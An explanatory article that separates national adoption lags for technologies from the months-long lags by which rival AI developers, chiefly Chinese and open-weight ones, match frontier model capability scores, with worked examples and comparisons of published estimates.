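# Adoption lags and frontier replication lags in AI forecasts

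## What are an adoption lag and a frontier replication lag?

The countries that use artificial intelligence (AI) most are not always the ones that build the leading models. In the first quarter of 2026, 70.1% of people aged 15 to 64 in the United Arab Emirates used generative AI, which produces text, code or images on request, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The figure for the United States was 31.3%, the 21st highest in the world. Yet the United States has produced every model to top the capability scale kept by the research group Epoch AI since 2023. The Emirates had none of the world's 200 best models when Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* compared them in 2025.

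The use of a technology and the ability to build it spread at different speeds. An adoption lag is the number of years between a technology's invention and its first use in a given country. A frontier replication lag, or replication lag for short, is the time between when a leading developer first shows a level of AI capability and when a rival's system reaches it, whether through copying or independent work. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) find an average adoption lag of 41 years. By Epoch AI's count, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

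### Both lags on one timeline

Each lag is the difference between two dates. Let v be the date at which somebody invents a technology, and a(c) the date at which people in country c first use it. The adoption lag of country c is

a(c) − v.

Now let x stand for a level of AI capability. The leading developer reaches it at date L(x), and rival j fields a system at the same level at date R(j, x). The replication lag of rival j at level x is

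R(j, x) − L(x).

Level x must be measured on some scale. It could be a score on a single test, but a model can be strong on one test and weak on another. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* therefore combines many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, into one scale, and x can be a number on that scale. The frontier at a given date is the highest x that anyone has reached by then. It depends on whether unreleased models count, because a company may run a model internally for months before outsiders can try it. Epoch AI's comparisons use models that developers have made public, so they describe the public frontier.

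A technology has one invention date, v, and a country's adoption lag for it ends when the first users appear there. L(x), by contrast, is a series of dates, one for each level of capability. Each advance by the leader starts a new lag, so a rival can keep matching each level seven months late, year after year, without ever catching up.

Economists often want to know how far one country trails others. They can measure this with a relative adoption lag, the difference between a follower country's adoption lag and that of the earliest adopters. If country e adopted earliest, the relative lag of country c is (a(c) − v) − (a(e) − v) = a(c) − a(e), because the invention date v cancels. A technology that stayed in laboratories for thirty years and then reached every country within the next five would have long adoption lags but short relative lags.

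Neither version measures how much people use a technology after it arrives, which is called the intensity of use. Economists might measure it by telephones installed or by kilowatt-hours of electricity per person. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (Comin and Mestieri, 2022) attributes a significant part of the nineteenth century's divergence in national incomes to differences in adoption lags, and the twentieth century's to differences in intensity of use. The Emirates' 70.1% and America's 31.3% measure how widely people have taken up generative AI, which has already arrived in both countries, so they are not lags. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* reports average usage of 32.9% in metropolitan counties and 16.2% in rural ones. An adoption lag doesn't capture this difference, because it depends only on the date of the first use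 anywhere in the country.

One measure in the economic literature looks much like a replication lag. It is the number of years since the United States had the level of use that another country has now. Fink and colleagues give the example of Vietnam, which in 1994 had as many personal computers per head as the United States had in 1980, so it trailed by 14 years. As in R(j, x) − L(x), a follower reaches the same level as a leader, but later. But the level here is a quantity of machines in use, and a country can reach it by importing them.

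### Where the two lags differ

An adoption lag is measured from the date of invention, and economists have some freedom in choosing that date. Fink and colleagues date the electric car from a General Motors prototype of 1973 and solar power from a silicon cell made at Bell Labs in 1954. For 4G mobile networks, they use the start of commercial service in Norway in 2009. An adoption lag measured from a commercial launch is shorter than one measured from a prototype simply because it leaves out the years when the inventors themselves had nothing fit to sell.

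A replication lag is measured from when the leader has a working system at level x, so it excludes the leader's own development time. The start date is again partly a matter of choice, and the choice matters more here because the lags are short. Epoch AI's data list a publication date of 20 December 2024 for OpenAI's model o3 and a release date of 16 April 2025. On the index, o3 scores 146.8. A version of Qwen3 that the Chinese company Alibaba released on 25 July 2025 scores 145.3. If x is 145 and o3 is treated as the first model past that mark, Alibaba's replication lag is a little over three months counting from o3's release, or about seven months counting from its announcement in December, assuming the announced version was as capable as the released one.

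The two lags also end at different events. The adoption lag ends when the technology is first used in country c, regardless of who built it. A hospital that rents an American model over the internet has adopted it. The frontier replication lag ends only when another developer fields a system that performs at level x, however many users rent the original model.

Open-weight models can shorten both lags. An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can download and run. According to Epoch AI's data, several Chinese models are open-weight, including DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, while OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude models of 2025 are available only through their makers' servers. If a leader published the parameters of its best model, a rival could field a system at level x within days, and that would count as replication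 by copying. If a follower publishes a model that has just caught up with level x, people in every country can start using that capability without waiting for a domestic developer to reach it. However, someone in an adopting country still has to put the model to use after downloading it.

An adoption lag measures how far behind a country's users are, including its firms, households and public services, while a replication lag measures how far behind a developer is, even when a table lists it under a country's name. Microsoft's 2025 comparison put Israel 11.6 months behind the frontier and China 5.3 months behind. According to the technology news site CTech, Israel's figure is based on Jamba Large 1.7, from AI21 Labs, and China's is based on DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus. If AI21 Labs had closed, Israel's figure would have changed immediately, even if Israelis had kept using AI in the same way.

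Trade economists have long distinguished between making a new good and using it. Posner's *International trade and technical change* (1961) argued that an innovation in one country can generate trade until other countries learn to reproduce it. Posner separates the imitation lag, the time local producers need to learn to make the new good, from the demand lag, the time local consumers need to start wanting it. A country imports the good after its consumers want it and before its firms can supply it. The length of this period is the imitation lag minus the demand lag, so the model has to treat them separately.

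Finally, published figures cover different followers. An average adoption lag is a mean over many countries (139 in the work of Fink and colleagues), and latecomers raise it. Anyone worried about a leader's head start looks instead at the nearest rival, the j with the smallest R(j, x) − L(x). The smallest number in a set can't exceed the average, so part of the gap between adoption lags of decades and replication lags of months comes from the choice of statistic. For 4G, the nearest-follower rule would give an adoption lag of zero, because the lag is measured from the Norwegian launch and Norway was a user from the first day.

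Averaging does not work for the frontier replication lag. Only seven countries had a model among the 200 best in Microsoft's comparison. Most of the others have never fielded a system near the frontier, so they have no date R(j, x) to average yet. Averaging only over the developers that did catch up would leave out the ones that never will, and would make replication look quicker than it is for a typical entrant.

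### An invented example

Suppose that developer A, in country P, shows an AI system that reads hospital scans as well as an experienced radiologist. Call that level of skill x. Developer B, in country Q, is working on the same problem. Country S has no AI developers. Hospitals in all three countries need a regulator's approval before they can use such a system, and the regulator in Q is slow.

| Date | Event | Symbol |
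|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | Developer A shows the first system at level x | v and L(x) |
| 1 October 2027 | Developer B fields a system at level x | R(B, x) |
| 1 March 2028 | A hospital in P first uses A's system | a(P) |
| 1 March 2029 | A hospital in S first uses A's system | a(S) |
| 1 March 2033 | A hospital in Q first uses A's system | a(Q) |

Developer B's replication lag is seven months. The adoption lags are one year for P, two for S and six for Q, an average of three years. Q's relative adoption lag against P is five years. All of these figures are for the same AI system and start from the same date.

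Country Q's developer, B, was the only one to match A, and it took seven months, yet Q's hospitals were the last to use the technology. Someone who knew only this seven-month replication lag might have expected Q's patients to benefit by 2028, while someone who knew only the six-year adoption lag might have thought Q was technologically behind and been surprised by developer B. No developer in country S replicated the system, but S was using it four years before Q.

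The table uses the same date for v and L(x), but an economist might reasonably date the invention from the first program that found tumours in scans at all, which came decades earlier and was much less skilled. Every adoption lag in the table would then need recalculating. A country's lag would grow if its first user of the technology was still a hospital that adopted the system in 2028 or later, and shrink if its hospitals had already bought the cruder programs. Developer B's frontier replication lag would still be seven months.

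### Why forecasters need a lag

A takeoff is a period when growth in AI capability, or in its economic effects, speeds up sharply. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder, such as a company or government, dominate all rivals. Whether a takeoff would give anyone such an advantage depends partly on how long it lasts compared with the replication lag.

Suppose that the takeoff begins at capability level x and ends at a much higher level y. The leader enters it at L(x) and completes it at L(y). The nearest rival enters at R(j, x). The leader is finished before that rival has even begun if

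L(y) − L(x) < R(j, x) − L(x),

that is, if the takeoff takes less time than the replication lag at its starting level. With a lag of seven months, a takeoff of four months would leave the leader at level y for three months while its nearest rival was still short of x. In a takeoff of three years the rival would enter after seven months and spend most of the period following close behind.

A leader can satisfy the inequality without dominating its rivals, because building factories or weapons may take longer than the three months it holds level y. A leader could also gain a decisive advantage in a slower takeoff if its lead widened on the way from x to y. But forecasters need a figure for the right-hand side even to ask whether a leader would dominate, and that figure has to describe rival developers.

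A forecast of economic takeoff needs the adoption lag. Output in a country rises when its firms and households use AI, so the forecaster has to know when the technology arrives there, a(c), and how intensively people use it afterwards. How soon a second developer matches the first matters less, though competition between them may lower the price.

Economists find that adoption takes decades. A forecaster who assumes a rival needs that long to match a leading developer will overestimate the leader's head start. The lag between developers is a matter of months, and a forecaster who assumes a country can put AI to use that quickly will expect the economic effects years too soon.

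## How do economists arrive at adoption lags of several decades?

Few countries recorded when someone there first used a tractor or telephone, but governments did keep yearly totals, such as tonnes of shipping, cars on the road and kilowatt-hours generated. Economists have collected these totals in a database called CHAT, which covers 104 technologies in over 150 countries across 200 years (Comin and Mestieri, 2013, *Technology Diffusion*). Some of the series begin long after the technology arrived, so Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, inferred the date of arrival from how use grew afterwards.

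### One curve in many positions

Comin and Mestieri plot the logarithm of electricity production over time for the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Kenya. Each curve climbs steeply at first and then flattens towards a steady slope. The curves have much the same shape, so the other three look like the American curve moved sideways and down. A curve lies further to the right if electricity reached the country later, and lower if the country uses less electricity for the size of its economy, regardless of when electricity arrived. Two numbers per country, the sizes of these two shifts, are then enough to describe how a technology spread.

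The two shifts look the same in any single year. A country with few telephones may have got them late, or may have had them for decades and bought few. The bend in the curve distinguishes the two cases. Comin and Hobijn explain the bend with a model in which a technology is a growing set of versions, which they call vintages, such as the first steamship and each improved design after it. A country that has just begun has few versions, so each additional one raises productivity a lot and use grows fast. Once it has many, another adds little, and growth settles to a slow trend. If a country's growth is still slowing sharply, it must have started recently.

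### The estimating equation

Let m(c, t) be the logarithm of the amount of a technology in use in country c in year t. In its simplest form the curve is

m(c, t) = β₁(c) + β₂t + β₃ ln(t − v − D(c)) + ε(c, t).

Here v is the year of invention and D(c) is the adoption lag. Their sum, v + D(c), is the year of arrival, and the logarithm contains the number of years since then. A larger D(c) moves the curve to the right. The term β₁(c) moves it up or down, β₂ is the long-run trend, β₃ sets how strongly the curve bends, and ε(c, t) is the variation the curve doesn't explain.

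This form leaves out income. Rich countries buy more of nearly everything, and their higher wages also make technology-based goods dearer to produce. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, which a journal published in 2018, estimate a fuller version:

m(c, t) = β₀(c, t) + β₁(c) + q(c, t) + β₂t + β₃[(μ − 1) ln(t − v − D(c)) − (1 − α)(q(c, t) − n(c, t))] + ε(c, t).

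| Added symbol | Meaning | How they set it |
|---|---|---|
| q(c, t) | Logarithm of the country's total output | From data; a country with twice the output has twice the demand |
| n(c, t) | Logarithm of its population, so that q − n measures output per head | From data |
| β₀(c, t) | Influences on all technologies in a country at once, such as its general productivity | Estimated by decade, once for Western countries and once for the rest |
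| μ | How much producers gain from having more versions of a technology | Fixed at 1.3, from studies of price mark-ups |
| α | The share of production costs that does not go to labour | Fixed at 0.3 |

Economists first estimate β₂ and β₃ from the countries with the longest and most reliable records, then apply those values to every other country. Comin and Hobijn use only the United States. Comin and Mestieri use the United States, Britain and France, substituting Germany where data for the early years of railways or tractors are missing. For each remaining country, they search numerically for the height β₁(c) and the lag D(c) that bring the curve closest to the data. Fink and colleagues follow the same framework, but alternate between estimating the lags and estimating the other terms until the estimates stop changing.

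The method assumes that the curve bends equally in every country. Comin and Mestieri tested this by letting the bend differ between countries, and in 94% of cases they could not reject a common bend. The method also assumes that a country's lag, D(c), never changes, so each improved version of a technology arrives as late as the original did. If a country sped up later, the estimate would mostly reflect how slow it was at the beginning, because the curve bends most there.

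### Two invented countries

Suppose somebody invents a machine in 1900. Country M first uses it in 1910 and country N in 1940, and N uses it half as intensively. For simplicity, we leave out the effects of income and the long-run trend, and set β₃(μ − 1) to 1. (Comin and Mestieri's average estimates imply about 1.1 for technologies they count in machines.) The number of machines then grows in proportion to the years since arrival, by 100 a year in M and 50 a year in N.

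| Year | Machines in M | Growth over the decade | Machines in N | Growth over the decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 4,000 | | 500 | |
| 1960 | 5,000 | 25% | 1,000 | 100% |
| 1970 | 6,000 | 20% | 1,500 | 50% |

An economist who sees only the totals can recover the dates. If the number of machines grew by a factor g between 1950 and 1960, the year of arrival a satisfies (1960 − a)/(1950 − a) = g, which gives

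a = (1950g − 1960)/(g − 1).

For M, g is 1.25 and a is 1910, which gives an adoption lag of 10 years. For N, g is 2 and a is 1940, which gives a lag of 40 years. N's lighter use does not affect its date, because halving the number of machines in both years does not change their ratio.

Data from the early years of adoption provide nearly all the information about the lag. Suppose M's records begin only in 2000, and its machines increase from 9,000 that year to 10,000 in 2010, or 11.1%. If the statistical office reports 9% by mistake, the same calculation puts M's first use in 1889, eleven years before the invention. An error of two percentage points in N's growth during the 1950s would have moved N's estimated date of first use by less than three months.

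In a draft paper, Comin and Hobijn (2008) estimate that steamships were adopted in 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. They count from 1788, the year of the first American patent for a steamboat design, so the lags are 25, 80, 113 and 171 years. The 1813 date is the starting year that best fits the later American totals, not a date from a port register. Japan had a larger fleet of steam and motor ships than Argentina, but Argentina gets the earlier date because its fleet was growing less steeply. The curve fits Japan very poorly because it cannot account for the destruction of almost the entire Japanese merchant fleet in the Second World War.

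### What the estimates are

| Work | Technologies | Countries | Average adoption lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comin and Hobijn (2010) | 15 | 166 | 45 years |
| Comin and Mestieri (published 2018) | 25 | 139 | 42 years |
| Fink and colleagues (2026) | 31 | 139 | 41 years |

The three averages are close together but far from independent, because all three teams rely on CHAT and on the same curve, and each later team mostly added technologies to the earlier list. Estimates for individual technologies vary more than the averages do. The 2008 draft gives passenger railways a lag of 101 years, while Comin and Mestieri later estimated 73 years from the same start date, 1825. The two estimates use different samples of countries and different reference curves. Comin and Hobijn doubted that the American curve was a good guide to passenger railways and telegraphs, because American use of both had declined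 by the end of the period.

The differences between technologies are much larger than the differences between the studies. Fink and colleagues' estimates run from over a century for mechanical cotton spindles to two years for 4G mobile networks:

| Technology | Clock starts | Average lag (years) | 10th to 90th percentile of countries | Estimates kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spindles | 1779 | 117 | 35 to 171 | 25 of 34 |
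| Telephones | 1876 | 51 | 1 to 92 | 49 of 139 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 12 to 66 | 60 of 121 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 39 to 65 | 35 of 62 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 | 36 to 38 | 21 of 26 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 11 to 17 | 63 of 64 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 1 to 9 | 43 of 45 |
| 3G | 2001 | 7 | 2 to 10 | 43 of 87 |
| 4G | 2009 | 2 | −1 to 4 | 32 of 54 |

The overall average of 41 years is a poor guide to any particular period because lags have shortened over time. Of the 1,275 estimates behind it, 818 concern technologies from before 1950 and average about 55 years, while the rest average 16.5 years. Lags were already falling before 1950, at almost the same rate as afterwards. Comin and Hobijn found in their draft that the lag was 4.3 years shorter for each decade later a technology was invented.

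Fink and colleagues' abstract gives a lag of 15 years for technologies invented after 2000, but their results do not support that number. The only such technologies in their data are 3G and 4G, with average lags of seven and two years, or about five years combined when weighted by the number of countries. The abstract may have the wrong period, since 15 is much closer to the 16.5 years for all technologies invented since 1950. That figure falls to 12 years without solar power and electric cars.

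### How far to trust them

Fink and colleagues began with 2,233 pairs of a country and a technology and kept 57% of them. They discarded an estimate if it put adoption more than ten years before the invention, or if the lag was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Comin and Hobijn, who kept 65% in their draft, describe three problems with the rest. Some series are too noisy to show a bend. Others bend the wrong way, as in African countries that went through decolonisation or civil war. Some begin long after adoption, like country M's records, which start in 2000.

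The filter probably favours long lags, because an estimate of 40 years with a margin of error of four passes the second test but an estimate of three years with the same margin fails. Comin and Hobijn warn of a bias in the other direction. Poor countries often have no usable data for the older technologies, which spread slowest, so their average lags may look too short. Fink and colleagues have data on about 30 technologies for a typical advanced economy and 12 for a typical African one. It is hard to say which bias is larger.

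Some of the surviving lag estimates are negative, which would literally mean that a technology was adopted before it was invented. The lowest one percent of estimates for the internet are −9 years or lower. These count as ordinary estimation error because the rule allows adoption up to ten years before invention. An error of that size matters little for spindles, but the ten-year allowance is five times the average lag for 4G.

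Fink and colleagues' data for 2G, 3G and 4G count the people who live within reach of a signal, whether or not they own a phone, so they measure lags in building networks rather than in adopting phones. Also, only 23 of 110 countries passed the filter for 2G.

The estimates also depend on the choice of v, the year from which the lag is measured. Fink and colleagues set v by a General Motors prototype, and their figures on electric cars in use begin 37 years later, in 2010. The average lag is also 37 years, and nearly every country is within a year or so of it. The estimate probably reflects the gap between the chosen prototype and the first year of data, since 21 countries are unlikely to have independently waited the same time. If Fink and colleagues had chosen a prototype from 1990, the lag would have been about 20 years.

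### An adoption lag for AI

There is no agreed starting date for measuring AI's adoption lag. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, published Fink and colleagues' paper and also the *World Intellectual Property Report 2026*, which counts from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 for generative AI. People in virtually every country were using ChatGPT within days. The report contrasts this with the telegraph and the car, which took around four decades to spread around the world.

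The contrast between the car and ChatGPT is real but overstated, because the car's lag is measured from Gottlieb Daimler's first motor vehicle in 1885, while ChatGPT's is measured from a finished product. Even the telegraph's date is unsettled. The foreword to WIPO's report places its release in the 1840s, while the working paper uses 1835.

Each of the rules that Fink and colleagues apply to other technologies has a counterpart in AI. Suppose that people in one country first used generative AI in 2022, and people in a second country in 2024:

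| Clock starts with | Similar to the rule for | Lag of the first country | Lag of the second country |
|---|---|---|---|
| The perceptron, an early trainable neural network (1958) | Electric cars: an early prototype | 64 years | 66 years |
| The transformer, the network design behind current language models (2017) | Solar power: the key component | 5 years | 7 years |
| OpenAI's GPT-3, which outside developers could use (2020) | 2G: the first launch | 2 years | 4 years |
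| ChatGPT (2022) | 4G: commercial service | 0 years | 2 years |

An author can make AI adoption look about as slow as electricity's by counting from 1958, or unprecedentedly fast by counting from 2022. The same dataset contains precedents for both choices of start date.

Extending the historical trend to AI gives a range of estimates. Fink and colleagues fit a line on which lags shrink by 1.1% for each year later that a technology was invented. For an invention of 2022, that line gives a lag of about eight years. Their separate line for technologies since 1990, which include only three mobile networks, gives about a year and a half. A 2026 economic forecast derives a ten-year lag from the same data. The estimate depends heavily on which older technologies AI is assumed to resemble, and the regressions cannot determine that.

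### Lags behind the earliest adopters

In the AI example, the second country's relative adoption lag is two years in every row. Relative lags are much smaller for recent technologies than for old ones. In Comin and Mestieri's estimates, the gap between an early-adopting country (at the 10th percentile of lags) and a late one (at the 90th) is 113 years for spindles and 88 for telephones. The gap is six years for the internet, with lags of three and nine years, six for personal computers, and eight for mobile phones. The average lag of 14 years for personal computers therefore consists largely of years when hardly anyone in any country had one.

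Average adoption lags can hide large differences in how technologies spread, and electric cars are an extreme case. Their average lag is 37 years, close to the 39 years for cars, but the 10th and 90th percentiles are only two years apart for electric cars, compared with 54 years for cars. The gap for electric cars may be so narrow partly because the data series is short, and the sample includes only 21 countries.

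The regional figures in Comin and Hobijn's draft also show shorter lags for newer technologies. On average, Sub-Saharan African countries adopted steam and motor ships 117 years after the United States, mobile phones seven years after and the internet four years after. In *An Intensive Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Mestieri (2010) estimate that the spread of lags across countries shrinks by two years for each decade later that a technology appears.

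A country can adopt a technology soon after the leading countries and still use it less. Economists estimate intensity of use from the height of the adoption curve, after allowing for the size of the economy and the date of arrival. Comin and Mestieri (2017) estimate that intensity of use in non-Western countries averages 47% of the Western level. Unlike the lags, this gap has widened for newer technologies, though Fink and colleagues find signs that it is closing for mobile networks.

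Low use of a technology is easy to mistake for late arrival. *World Technology Usage Lags* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) compared countries by the measure that put Vietnam 14 years behind the United States in personal computers. By that measure, Uruguay was 41 years behind in electricity in 1990, because it produced as much per person as the United States had in 1949. The figure equals Fink and colleagues' average adoption lag but means something different, since Uruguay could have built its first power station in the same year as the United States and still have been 41 years behind in 1990. The measure has the advantage of not needing a fitted curve or an invention date, but it mixes late arrival with light use. It can also be negative when people in a country use a technology more than Americans do, as was true of mobile phones in 28 of 145 countries in 2000.

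### Who makes the technology

CHAT records machines in use or output produced with them. Its car series counts passenger cars on the road, and its internet series counts people with access. It measures oxygen steelmaking in tonnes of steel, which shows that a country was operating the furnaces, but the country may have bought them abroad. None of these series records when a second producer learned to make the technology.

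The model behind the curve also leaves out that event. New versions appear on a world frontier at a steady rate, without any developer having to invent them. A firm in each country decides whether to pay the cost of bringing a version in, and if it pays, it becomes the only supplier there. No firm leads the frontier or catches up with it. This is a sensible simplification for the question Comin and his co-authors were asking. As Comin and Mestieri point out in their 2013 chapter, a few countries do most of the world's research and development, and companies elsewhere are mainly concerned with getting access to existing technologies.

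The 1901 date for Japan's adoption of steamships, for example, comes from the tonnage of its fleet. The estimate would be the same whether Japanese shipyards had built every vessel or Japan had bought them all from Britain.

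## How far behind the leading AI models are their rivals?

Most estimates from 2026 put the leading AI developers' closest rivals three to eight months behind. The estimates vary widely, partly because they compare different models and partly because there are several reasonable ways to convert the same test scores into a lag in months.

### From scores to months

Analysts measure a replication lag by looking up when the frontier first reached the rival's score on a scale such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index's units have no natural meaning, so the scale is anchored by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability had been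 improving by 6 points a year.

The table applies the method to Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026. Each model in the first column led the index when it came out.

| Leading model | Score | Released | First Chinese model to score as high | Released | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 126.2 | March 2023 | Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 18 |
| o1 | 142.7 | December 2024 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | July 2025 | 7 |
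| o3 | 147.1 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | August 2025 | GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 6 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | February 2026 | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 5 |

The lags seem to be falling, but the next row, for GPT-5.4 Pro, would break the pattern. That model came out on 5 March 2026, and no Chinese model in the data had matched it by 1 September, almost six months later.

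Small differences in score can also change a lag by months. DeepSeek-V2 came within 1.6 points of GPT-4 in May 2024. If that counts as a match, the first lag in the table is 14 months instead of 18.

### Three ways to match uneven releases

Developers release models at irregular intervals, so a rival's score usually falls between those of two frontier models. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026, scores 157.3. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had reached 156.2 on 5 February, and its GPT-5.4 Pro reached 158.6 on 5 March. There are three ways to choose the starting date:

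| Match Kimi K3 with | Clock starts | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| The next frontier model above it | 5 March 2026 | 4.4 months |
| The next frontier model below it | 5 February 2026 | 5.3 months |
| A trend line fitted to the frontier models | about 10 February 2026 | 5.1 months |

The first method follows the definition of a replication lag most closely, because 5 March is when a public model first scored at least 157.3. It tends to give the shortest lag, since the leader may have passed that level before it had a model ready to release. Matching the rival with the next model below it gives the time since the release of the best model that the rival has clearly equalled. The trend-line method assumes that progress is continuous, so the result depends less on when any one model was released, but the line can differ from the actual frontier. In mid-July 2026 the line was at 163.4, while the best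 public model scored 162.5.

For Kimi K3, the choice of method makes a difference of less than a month, because the two OpenAI models came out four weeks apart. The choice mattered much more when frontier releases were rare. GPT-4 scored 126.2, and almost a year passed before Claude 3 Opus beat it with 126.5. A rival that scored 126.3 in July 2024 would have been five months behind by the first method and sixteen months behind by the second.

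Comparing a model with any older model that has a similar score can understate its lag behind the frontier. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is within half a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which was only seven weeks older. But Opus 4.8 was not at the frontier when it came out, because GPT-5.4 Pro had passed that score in March. The seven weeks are therefore Moonshot's lag behind Anthropic's main product, and its lag behind the frontier was longer.

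### What the estimates compare

In October 2025 Epoch AI compared open-weight models with the best models of any kind, which were nearly always closed, meaning that outsiders could use them only through the developer's servers. For each score that both groups had reached since January 2023, it measured how much later the open-weight models reached it. The average lag was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, which Epoch AI rounds to three months in its headline. The gap sometimes vanished, as in the summer of 2024, when Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B was level with the closed leader until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

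Epoch AI used a different method in May 2026. For every day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months. This doesn't show that open-weight models had fallen further behind since October, because an average over days includes the time between releases. A model that is four months behind when it comes out is six months behind two months later if no better open-weight model has replaced it.

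Epoch AI's figure of seven months for the lag of Chinese models, with a range of 4 to 14, is also an average over days, from 2023 to the end of 2025. It is twice the October figure for open-weight models, even though nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. One possible reason is that the open-weight group also includes Meta's models, which were ahead of the Chinese ones for part of that time. Another is that Epoch AI treated Chinese and American models as equal only if they were within one point of each other, which is probably stricter than its test for open-weight models.

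The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, and found it about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI has its own scale, based on a statistical method for marking exams. The method gives every model i an ability θ(i) and every task j a difficulty δ(j), and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

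1 / (1 + e^−(θ(i) − δ(j))).

CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, and rescales the abilities so that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving.

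Epoch AI's scores give nearly the same lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro as CAISI's estimate of eight months. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 149.2, and the first frontier model to score higher, GPT-5, was eight and a half months older. Epoch AI's average lag is lower, at four months, because it allows for noise and follows the best open-weight model at each date. In late April that was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, at 151.0.

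In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reported a smaller gap for an open-weight model from another Chinese company. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 and performed about as well overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

Several groups have measured hacking ability separately, because defenders want to know how soon anyone will be able to download a model as capable as today's best closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, estimates that open-weight models trail by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly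 seven months older. AISI considers the attack simulations weaker evidence because it has few of them.

In April, Lyptus Research put the gap on cyber tasks at 5.7 months, according to the technology news site The Decoder. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranked Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model on a cyber version of the ECI. The gap also varies across other skills. In a September result listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open-weight models were about seven months behind at reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

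In the newest estimate, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (3 December 2026), Raschka counted how many days open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight models with the frontier, since 2023 | 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | Chinese with American models, since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
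| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with the American frontier | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight with closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with the American frontier | 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight with closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 with closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro with closed models | 3 months |

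These figures cover the best open-weight or Chinese model at the time, or one chosen because it might be the best, so they don't describe a typical rival. They also don't measure how the lag varies among individual firms and countries.

### Eight points or four months?

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were four months and 8 points behind the frontier. But the frontier rises by 14 points a year, so gaining 8 points takes about seven months.

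The two figures measure the same shortfall in different ways. The time gap is the time since the leader had the rival's score, and the score gap is how many points ahead the leader is today. If the leader has gained g points in the h months since it had the rival's score, then its speed in points a year was

12 × g / h.

With g = 8 and h = 4, the frontier would have risen by 24 points a year, much faster than it did. The conflict comes mainly from how Epoch AI treats measurement error. Scores on the index are uncertain by two or three points either way. To allow for this in the time gap, Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the test results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of these resamples. An open-weight model can therefore count as having caught up with a closed model that is probably slightly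 better.

The score gap is the average difference between the central scores, with no such allowance. When Epoch AI also required the open-weight model's central score to be higher, the time gap grew from four months to six. With g = 8 and h = 6, the frontier's speed is 16 points a year, and rounding alone could explain the difference from 14. The 8-point score gap is therefore best paired with the six-month time gap.

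Even with consistent rules, the two gaps can move separately. The following table uses Epoch AI's September scores and the next frontier model above.

| Date | What happened | Score gap | Score gap at 14 points a year | Time gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April 2026 | Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 | 7.6 points | 6.5 months | 5.0 months |
| 23 April 2026 | OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro | 10.7 points | 9.2 months | 5.1 months |
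| 16 July 2026 | Moonshot released Kimi K3 | 5.2 points | 4.4 months | 4.4 months |
| 1 September 2026 | Neither side had improved on its best score | 5.2 points | 4.4 months | 5.9 months |

The score gap widens as soon as the leader releases a better model, while the time gap grows by a day every day and shrinks only when the rival releases something better. OpenAI's release in April added three points to the score gap, but the time gap grew by only the three days that had passed. Over the summer, neither side produced a better model, so the score gap didn't change and the time gap grew by a month and a half.

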